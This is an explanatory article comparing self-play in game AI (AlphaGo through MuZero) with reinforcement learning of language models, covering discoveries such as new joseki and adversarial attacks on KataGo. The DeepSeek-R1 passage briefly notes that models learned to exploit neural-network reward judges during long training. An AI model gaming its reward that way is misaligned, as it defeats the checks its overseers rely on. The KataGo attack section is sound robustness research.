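# Self-play in games as a precedent for language models learning new strategies

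## How game systems and language models learn from reward

In self-play, a game program trains against copies or past versions of itself. DeepMind used this method in 2017 to build AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten one of the world's best human players, and it had come to prefer some moves that were new to professionals. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now trained in a related way. They attempt problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this will give language models strategies that no person has thought of, as self-play did in Go.

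Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts and receives a reward, and training adjusts the system to make rewarded actions more likely. Much of the disagreement depends on how the two methods differ in detail. A very small game is enough to introduce the terms.

### The basic terms, in tic-tac-toe

A program that plays X in tic-tac-toe chooses squares using a *policy*, which is the probability it gives to each possible action in a given situation. On the empty board, it might give 40% to the centre, 10% to each corner and 5% to each side square. The *reward* is a number the program receives when the game ends, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from start to reward, which here is a single game of five to nine moves.

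The *value function* is a learned estimate of the final result from a given situation. In tic-tac-toe, if X has two lines that each need one more cross, and O can block only one of them, the value for X is close to +1 even though the game isn't over. A program with a good value function can judge a position without playing it out.

In self-play, the same program plays both X and O. At first both sides play badly and most wins are accidents. Once O has learned to block, X can win only by making two threats at once, so the opponent improves about as fast as the player. Training is *tabula rasa* (Latin for "blank slate") if it starts with only the rules and random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), without human examples. It also needs a *simulator*, a program that gives the exact result of any action and can return to any situation. For a board game, the simulator is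 just the rules written as code.

Even in tic-tac-toe, a player can be rewarded for a bad move. Suppose X opens badly, O fails to take advantage, and X wins. The reward of +1 applies to the bad opening as well as the good moves after it. Working out which actions deserved the reward is called the credit assignment problem. Averaging over a few thousand games solves it in tic-tac-toe, but it matters a great deal in longer tasks.

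### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, started from human play. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network to predict expert moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved it by self-play (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). In October 2015 the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020).

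AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, followed in October 2017 and used no human games. After 40 days of training, a larger version won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaZero, introduced in December 2017, used a single algorithm to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game and again starting from only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games, and then lost none of 100 games against it.

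MuZero, introduced in November 2019, was not given the rules of the games it played. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned its own model of each game from experience. MuZero matched AlphaZero on the three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*, the learned model covers only how good the current position is, which action is best, and how good the last action was.

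### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and returns a policy over the possible moves and a value for the position. The search, *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations. The policy steers it towards plausible moves, and the value function lets it stop and judge a position partway through a game. Training then repeats four steps:

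1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it sends 1,600 simulated lines of play through the search. The more of them pass through a move, the higher the probability that move gets, and the program picks its move from these new probabilities.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. For every position in the game the program stores the position, the search's move probabilities and the eventual result.
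3. Training adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search's probabilities and its value comes closer to the actual result.
4. The updated network goes back into the search, and new games begin.

Written as a formula, step 3 reduces the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *z* is the actual result (+1 or −1), *v* is the network's value for the position, **π** is the list of move probabilities from the search, and **p** is the network's own list. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last keeps the weights θ small, with *c* setting how strongly, so that the network does not simply memorise its games.

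The second term is the important one. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, and the search, after looking ahead, gives it 60%. The network's target for that move is now 60%, whether the player goes on to win or lose. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a *policy-improvement operator*, a procedure that turns a policy into a reliably better one, which can then serve as a training target. After training, the network's first guess is close to what previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from that guess. The program repeated this loop over 4.9 million games in the three-day run.

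In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang*, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical explains how this can work from random weights, even though the search starts out relying on a meaningless value function. The first rounds mostly train the value function. It is fairly easy to tell who is ahead when a Go board is nearly full, and even random games supply plenty of such positions. Good judgements about endings then spread back through the search to the middle of the game, and the policy doesn't improve much until that happens. Jang adds that the improvement is a rule of thumb, not a guarantee. If the value estimates go wrong, the search can recommend worse moves than the network would have chosen unaided.

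### How a language model is trained

A language model is also a policy. Its actions are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its situation is the text so far. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems for language models, likewise treats each token as an action that adds the token to the text.

A language model, however, could not learn from a random start, because random tokens would almost never form a correct solution to a mathematics problem and the reward would stay at zero. Two random Go players still produce a winner, so they can learn from their first game.

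Training a language model begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict each token in a huge body of human writing from the tokens before it. The resulting *pretrained model* is good at continuing text but not much use for answering questions. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

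Developers then train the model further, in ways that Lambert divides into three kinds. *Instruction fine-tuning* uses example answers to teach the question-and-answer format. *Preference fine-tuning* moves the model towards answers that people like better, usually by RL with rewards from a second network that predicts human preferences. The newest kind, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), is the one to compare with AlphaGo Zero. A *verifiable reward* comes from a check, such as a unit test for code, a match with a known answer or a proof checker.

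*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simple procedure. The model writes an answer, and a program compares it with the known correct answer and gives a reward of 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. The gains were small. On a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

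Much larger gains followed within months. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on example answers. The model wrote 16 complete answers to each question. Simple rules checked the final result, and a second reward went to answers that put the reasoning and the result in their proper places. DeepSeek-AI didn't use neural networks as judges because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training runs. The average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total, which happens to be close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

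What happens after the check is a *policy-gradient update*. In its simplest form it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ stands for the model's weights and Δθ for the change training makes to them. The rollout has *T* steps. At step *t*, the model is in situation *s<sub>t</sub>* (the question plus the answer so far) and takes action *a<sub>t</sub>* (the next token). Its policy π<sub>θ</sub> gives the probability of that action, and ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub> is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely in that situation. *R* is the reward for the whole rollout. A positive *R* makes every action in the rollout more likely, a negative *R* makes every action less likely, and an *R* of zero changes nothing. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives this version for language models, in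 which each token receives the reward of the full answer.

Developers usually replace *R* with a comparison between answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, with rewards of 1 and 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A right answer counts for more when right answers are rarer. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this training can make it better at that problem.

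Many versions also subtract a penalty when the model's probabilities differ from those of a reference copy. This keeps the model close to what it learned from human text, though how close varies. DeepSeek used a light penalty for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the whole run.

The same update appears in the original AlphaGo. After learning from human games, its policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and Silver and colleagues adjusted it with this formula, setting *R* to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only on human games. Today's language models are closer to the AlphaGo of 2016 than to AlphaGo Zero in that they start from human examples and then learn from final results. However, they have no opponent in the standard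 method. They train on questions that people have collected, which do not get harder as the model improves.

The other large difference is *reward density*, the amount of usable training signal each rollout yields, which is much lower for a language model. AlphaGo Zero gets a new target for its policy at every move, whereas a language model gets one number for an answer that, as Dwarkesh points out, can run to more than 100,000 tokens. That number doesn't directly show which tokens mattered. This is the same problem as the bad opening in the tic-tac-toe game, but in a far longer game. It makes learning less efficient, though DeepSeek's results show that a language model can still learn a great deal.

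AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, by playing against itself as it improved and searching at every move. This training produced strategies that people had not found in centuries of play. It is unclear whether training that starts from human text and rewards whole answers will also produce new strategies.

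## What the game systems found that people had not

To count as a discovery, a strategy should be absent from the record of human play, better than what it replaces, and more than a deeper calculation of an idea that people already had. Novelty alone is not enough, because two players making random moves in Go soon reach a position that nobody has seen before and that nobody learns from.

The test about calculation matters because a move can look like a new idea when the machine has only searched further ahead using old ones. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes how the second game astonished him. Deep Blue gradually built up an advantage and left him no chance to fight back, and he accused IBM of cheating. Yet its chess knowledge came from people, and it won by examining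 far more positions than a person can. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, separate this computing power from two more interesting sources of superhuman play: new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played its most famous move, move 37, on 10 March 2016 in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Shoulder hits are common, but players normally make them closer to the edge, because from further out they concede too much territory. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo's play in this game surprised the expert commentators. Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying, "Surely,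 AlphaGo is creative." He had thought of it as merely a machine until he saw the move.

Google DeepMind gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* explains that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human player would make it, which AlphaGo could calculate because it had learned from human games. The number measures how strange the move would look to people, not how good it was.

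AlphaGo played the move because of its search. At each step of a simulated line of play, the search picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest total of two numbers:

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. *U* is a bonus that depends on *P*, the probability the policy gives the move, and *N*, the number of times the search has already tried it. Silver and colleagues give this rule for AlphaGo Zero, and the original AlphaGo used the same form. If the policy gives a rival move a probability of 20%, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 matches the rival's bonus only after the search has tried the rival about 2,000 times. The blogger katbailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, concludes that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome such a low probability.

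Move 37 was almost absent from human play, but it is harder to say whether it was better than the usual moves. AlphaGo won the game, but showing that the move was better would take many games from the same position, with and without it. The test about calculation gives a mixed result. AlphaGo's policy alone would hardly ever have chosen the move, so search must have found it. But search can't examine every continuation so early in a game of Go, so AlphaGo also had to judge the positions it reached, which it had learned to do through self-play.

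Two games later, Lee won with move 78, which Google DeepMind says also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. People can evidently find such moves too, so an idea's low probability doesn't show that people can't think of it.

### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences

AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence because it played millions of games and researchers could compare its patterns of play with human ones. The corner of the board is the best place to compare them. Go players have worked out *joseki* over centuries, standard corner sequences that give both sides a fair result, and professionals have memorized many of them.

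AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from. Silver and colleagues recorded when five common human joseki (standard corner sequences) first appeared in its self-play, and which corner sequence it played most often at different stages. At 10 hours, the sequence it played most often included a weak move. At 47 hours, it was the "3-3 invasion", in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge, and which professionals also play often. AlphaGo Zero later switched to a variation that professionals had not known.

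The rest of AlphaGo Zero's play developed in a similar way, from capturing stones greedily at 3 hours, like a beginner, to a balanced game with several battles at 70 hours. The exception was ladders, in which one player threatens to capture on every move and the other keeps extending the threatened stones, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Ladders are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, so it could be ahead of people in one part of the game while missing something a beginner knows. Some later programs get help with ladders. For example, KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has an input that marks which stones a ladder can capture.

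The new joseki were absent from the human record, and the evidence that they were better is strong but indirect. AlphaGo Zero preferred them, and it was far stronger than anyone who played the old ones. To check that its strength came from self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The Chinese champion Ke Jie made a more sweeping claim before AlphaGo Zero appeared, saying after his 3–0 loss to AlphaGo Master in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

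Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap between two players' scores, give a rough idea of how much AlphaGo Zero relied on calculation. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while no human player has gone above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. On this scale, the network without search was weaker than the best professionals, and search made up the difference. Its joseki, the standard corner sequences, probably depended less on search than most of its play did, because they come up in every game and training kept copying the results of past searches into the policy. By the end of training, the network could probably play its new joseki without search, much as a professional plays the old ones from memory.

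### AlphaZero's chess openings

In chess openings, self-play mostly rediscovered what people already knew. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero came to play all 12 of the most popular human openings, each appearing more than 100,000 times in an online database, frequently during training.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero several times from different random weights and compared its opening preferences with five centuries of recorded human games. AlphaZero began by giving White's 20 legal first moves about the same probability, and a million training steps narrowed this to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves. Human play became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800, almost every recorded game began with the king's pawn moving two squares.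 By the end of the twentieth century, top-level play had the equivalent of between three and four equally likely first moves. McGrath and colleagues don't know why AlphaZero's choices narrowed while people's widened. One possible reason is that AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner, while the human record consists mainly of games by fairly good players.

The most useful result for judging novelty concerns the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings. Black has two main replies, which many players now consider equally good. One is the Berlin defence, which experts rated slightly worse until Kramnik championed it. AlphaZero's network gave the Berlin a probability of about 90% in two of the four training runs, and gave the other reply more than 85% in the remaining two.

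A self-taught program can therefore strongly prefer a move that is no better than the alternative. The same may be true of AlphaGo Zero's joseki. Silver and colleagues' timeline follows a single run, and although the new variation was clearly good enough for a superhuman player, another run might have settled on a different one.

AlphaZero appears to have moved away from human ideas later in training. McGrath and colleagues tested whether they could read familiar chess concepts from the activity inside the network. One was the threat score used by the chess program Stockfish, which is calculated with a formula that people wrote. This score became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it became stronger still. The researchers could show that AlphaZero's evaluation of threats had diverged from the human formula, but not what had replaced it.

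### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to extract such ideas and teach them to people. They represented a concept as a list of weights, **v**, on the artificial neurons in one layer of AlphaZero's network. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search liked best with lines that it had rejected. They then looked for the simplest list of weights that scored the chosen line at least as highly as the rejected one at every step:

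$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the layer's activity *t* moves into the chosen line, and **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is its activity at the same point in the rejected line. Minimising ‖**v**‖<sub>1</sub>, the total size of the weights, pushes most of them to zero. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

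This method finds many concepts, including familiar ones and some that apply to only one position. To narrow them down, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late. They then checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

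The last filter measured novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and reduced each set to its basic patterns of activity. They then calculated how well each set of patterns could reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

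The **u**'s are the basic patterns, *k* is how many of them the reconstruction may use, and β and γ are the amounts of each. The first term is the error when the patterns come from human games, and the second is the error when they come from AlphaZero's. A positive score means that the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. This test of novelty is stricter than whether commentators were surprised, but it covers only a sample of grandmaster games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, and players may know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

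In the experiment, the earlier version of AlphaZero learned to choose the right moves in new positions from its policy alone, without search. It learned as much about a concept from fifty passes through a small set of examples as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The concepts must therefore contain something reusable, because a calculation that worked in only one position would not have helped in the others.

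Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. The players then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

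| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives the fourth player's scores as 38% and 44%. The 44% fits 7 correct answers out of 16, not out of 15.

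One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. This allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, a sacrifice that would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. Strong players are familiar with both provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but the combination was new, and the grandmaster missed it. Queen sacrifices also usually bring an immediate gain, while this one brought a long-term advantage.

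The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, and any whole-number changes that fit those counts and that average have a standard error of at least 0.3. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who were shown ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with players who search for non-obvious ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

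### What professional Go players learned

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with a superhuman program's alternatives and counted a move as novel if it had not appeared earlier in the recorded games. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made significantly better decisions and played novel moves more often, and novelty became associated with higher quality.

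*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years, with younger players improving much more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment from an earlier study by Shin and colleagues. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. This makes it unlikely that professionals were all getting better for some other reason.

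Many of the players may have copied moves from a program. This matters less here than it would in a study of human creativity, because a copied move still shows that the program had found something people weren't playing. The bigger problem is that a Go program judged the quality of the moves, so players who imitate programs will score well.

Some of the new moves may also have been less foreign than they seemed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites research that replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's more often over time, with a steep rise from 2017. Human play was already moving slowly toward the program's, and the programs sped it up. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that some of the changes in Go openings look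 less "alien" in historical context. Given another century or so, professionals might have discovered part of what the programs found.

### How people beat a superhuman program

People have learned to consistently beat Go programs like AlphaGo Zero, even though Elo ratings suggest they would rarely win. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, and no human has exceeded 3,900. That gap of 1,285 points implies that the human would win about one game in 1,600.

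Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program meant to defeat KataGo. They used an AlphaZero-style method, with the main change that the adversary always played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones that searched more.

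The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Because these wins could be seen as a technicality, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo to prevent early passing and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary found a weakness in how KataGo plays. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the entire ring, a danger KataGo does not detect in time. The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo using 4,096 steps of search per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this much search makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs that the adversary had never played. A human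 player who copied the attack without a computer's help won 14 of 15 games.

The adversary was not good at Go and lost to amateurs. It is an odd case for the three tests because reinforcement learning had found a strategy that people hadn't been using, but the strategy was useless against a human club player. It was highly effective against the strongest programs in the world, including KataGo.

In practice, self-play can leave such a weakness uncorrected because both sides make the same errors, although an idealised form of self-play does converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If KataGo misjudges the danger to a ring of stones, its opponent, which is also KataGo, misses the opportunity to attack it. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and fix the exploits that are easy to discover, which leaves the ones that its own style of play rarely reaches.

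"Superhuman" therefore describes a program's results against opponents who play normally, and some of its evaluations may still be no better than a person's. This weakens the earlier evidence only a little, because corner sequences come up in every game, and a strong opponent had tested AlphaGo Zero's evaluations of them millions of times. Its evaluations of positions that almost never arise in self-play deserve much less trust.

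KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that further training of an existing adversary produced a new version of the ring attack, which won 65% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack too. The researchers then trained another adversary, which used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. The lower win rates suggest that the repairs made attacks harder to find, but these positions are still easy for people to play correctly.

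## The case that reinforcement learning will repeat the leap

Several of the people behind DeepMind's game systems expect the same kind of training to take AI past human methods in other fields. Their argument has three premises:

1. Game systems overtook people because they learned from results instead of imitating experts.
2. Mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check also supply results.
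3. Training on results keeps making a system better as developers add computing power, and it doesn't stop at human ability.

If all three hold, enough training on results will carry AI systems past human methods wherever a program can check the work.

Imitation pushes a network away from any move that experts would not have made, even a better one, while training on results makes an unusual move more likely if it leads to wins. The best evidence that this difference matters is that AlphaGo Zero beat a network of the same design trained to imitate experts.

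Rich Sutton, one of the founders of RL, sees a similar pattern across 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he says that researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition first tried to build in what people knew, then lost to more general methods that made better use of growing computing power. This history is better evidence for the value of computing power than for the value of learning from results, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching and learned very little.

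In mathematics, a proof checker can do the job that the rules do in Go. It accepts any valid proof, whether or not a person would have written it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

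A proof checker gives an ordinary proof the same reward as an original one. Unlike the reward for winning at Go, this reward favours new methods only on problems that the usual methods can't solve. Mathematics has plenty of such problems. Programming also has scores, such as how fast a program runs, that leave room to beat the best human work.

The claim about computing power is the boldest of the three. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and co-led MuZero, defends it in *From AlphaGo to AGI*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia. He recalls that a bigger network and more games always gave a better player, and he hopes that language models can "exchange compute for intelligence" in the same way. In Go, at least, the improvement continued past human level.

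People who accept this argument disagree about how much to rely on human data. Some would build on language models trained on human writing, while others want systems that learn mainly from their own experience.

### Building on pretrained models

RL needs some successes to learn from, and pretraining supplies the first of them. If a problem had only one correct solution, 20 tokens long, a model choosing at random from 100,000 possible tokens would need about 10<sup>100</sup> attempts to find it. But the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero could solve some competition problems before any RL.

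Antonoglou, who later co-founded the AI company ReflectionAI, thinks language models picked up some reasoning from online text in which people explain their thinking. There isn't much of this text, so he expects further improvement to come from reinforcement learning. He borrows the idea of a policy-improvement operator from AlphaZero. Developers use extra computing power to get better answers than the model would normally give, train the model to give those answers straight away, and repeat. AlphaZero used search to find better moves in Go. For a language model, Antonoglou suggests having a second network or the model itself judge which answers are better.

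He also says that AlphaZero got rid of AlphaGo's blind spots, such as the one Lee Sedol exploited with move 78. The ring attack on KataGo, which learned in much the same way, suggests that he is too optimistic about this.

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that current RL covers too few kinds of task. It compares RL's situation to that of language models before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, developers usually had to train a model separately for each task. GPT-3 had learned from so much text that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar jump from RL across thousands of environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

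They estimate how much training this would take. By their count, DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. Raising the computing power for RL to the level that leading developers spent on pretraining means multiplying it by about 1,000, which would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They round this up to 10,000. The count of problems may be too high. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model, wrote 16 answers per question, so its 5.3 million answers covered at most about 333,000 questions. But a twofold error matters little in such a rough estimate.

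To create enough tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. This rewards the model for matching human software, not for improving on it, although the model can write the code in its own way. The model might learn to notice its own mistakes and keep working through very long projects, which would also help with problems that nobody has solved. Barnett and colleagues expect the resulting models to fall short of people's open-ended abilities, and they see the method as a step toward whatever comes next.

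Some tasks have no automatic score. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes how language-model agents, which are models that take actions as well as write text, can learn from these tasks too. The agent tries its own actions and trains on what happens next, such as how a website responds to a click, so it can learn things that its human examples didn't include. This helps the agent learn what its actions do, but a reward is the most direct way to learn whether they were a good idea.

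### Why human data might be a limit

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In their joint paper, he and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, game systems discovered knowledge for themselves, but only in closed problems with exact rewards. Language models became far more general in the era of human data but lost much of this ability to discover. Silver and Sutton expect an *era of experience* to combine generality with discovery. They use "experience" to mean data that a system generates by acting and seeing what happens. They reject any fixed method of producing this data because the data has to improve as the system does, and a good system would soon outgrow a fixed method.

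Silver and Sutton particularly object to rewards based on what people think of a proposal before anyone has tried it. A model that learns from such rewards can't discover a strategy that its judges underrate. An expert who reads cake recipes, for instance, might give a low score to a strange one that tastes good. If people instead bake the cakes and report how they taste, the reward reflects what happened. Silver and Sutton call this a *grounded reward*. Other examples are exam results for a language tutor and the measured strength of a new material.

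Silver and Sutton also suggest how to fit such rewards to what a user wants. If the user wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a single reward, then adjust the mixture according to whether the user is satisfied. This would extend the argument well beyond mathematics and code, to any work with measurable consequences. They acknowledge, though, that real-world trials, such as those of a new drug, would still take a long time.

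A system trained on human writing may also inherit human mistakes. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver imagines releasing a language model in a world where everyone believes the earth is flat. Unless the model could interact with the real world, he says, it would keep believing this too, even if it kept improving its own code. This is a good argument for letting AI run experiments but a weak one for training it without human text. The people who overturned such beliefs had usually grown up with them, and a pretrained model that could run experiments might overturn them too.

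Exploration is a better reason to see human text as an obstacle. Silver and Sutton note that strong expectations from human data have made systems explore less. RL can only reinforce what a system tries. If pretraining gives a good approach a probability of one in a million, the model will need about a million attempts, on average, to try it once. A system without human examples might try the approach sooner, though far more of its attempts would be nonsense.

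Even so, Silver and Sutton want the new era to build on today's technology rather than start from nothing. Their main example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs. Silver's company takes a more radical approach.

### Ineffable Intelligence and simulated worlds

Silver left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a startup in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, in Europe's largest ever seed round. Silver told WIRED that he wanted a leading lab to focus entirely on RL, instead of treating it as a small part of a company devoted to language models. He calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel", a shortcut that has worked amazingly well, and compares systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

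Ineffable Intelligence wants to build what it calls a *superlearner*. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes this as a system with no pretraining and no imitation that could rediscover human language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Both work at Sequoia, which co-led the company's funding round. *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another investor, says the company's thesis is that human knowledge itself is the limit on intelligence.

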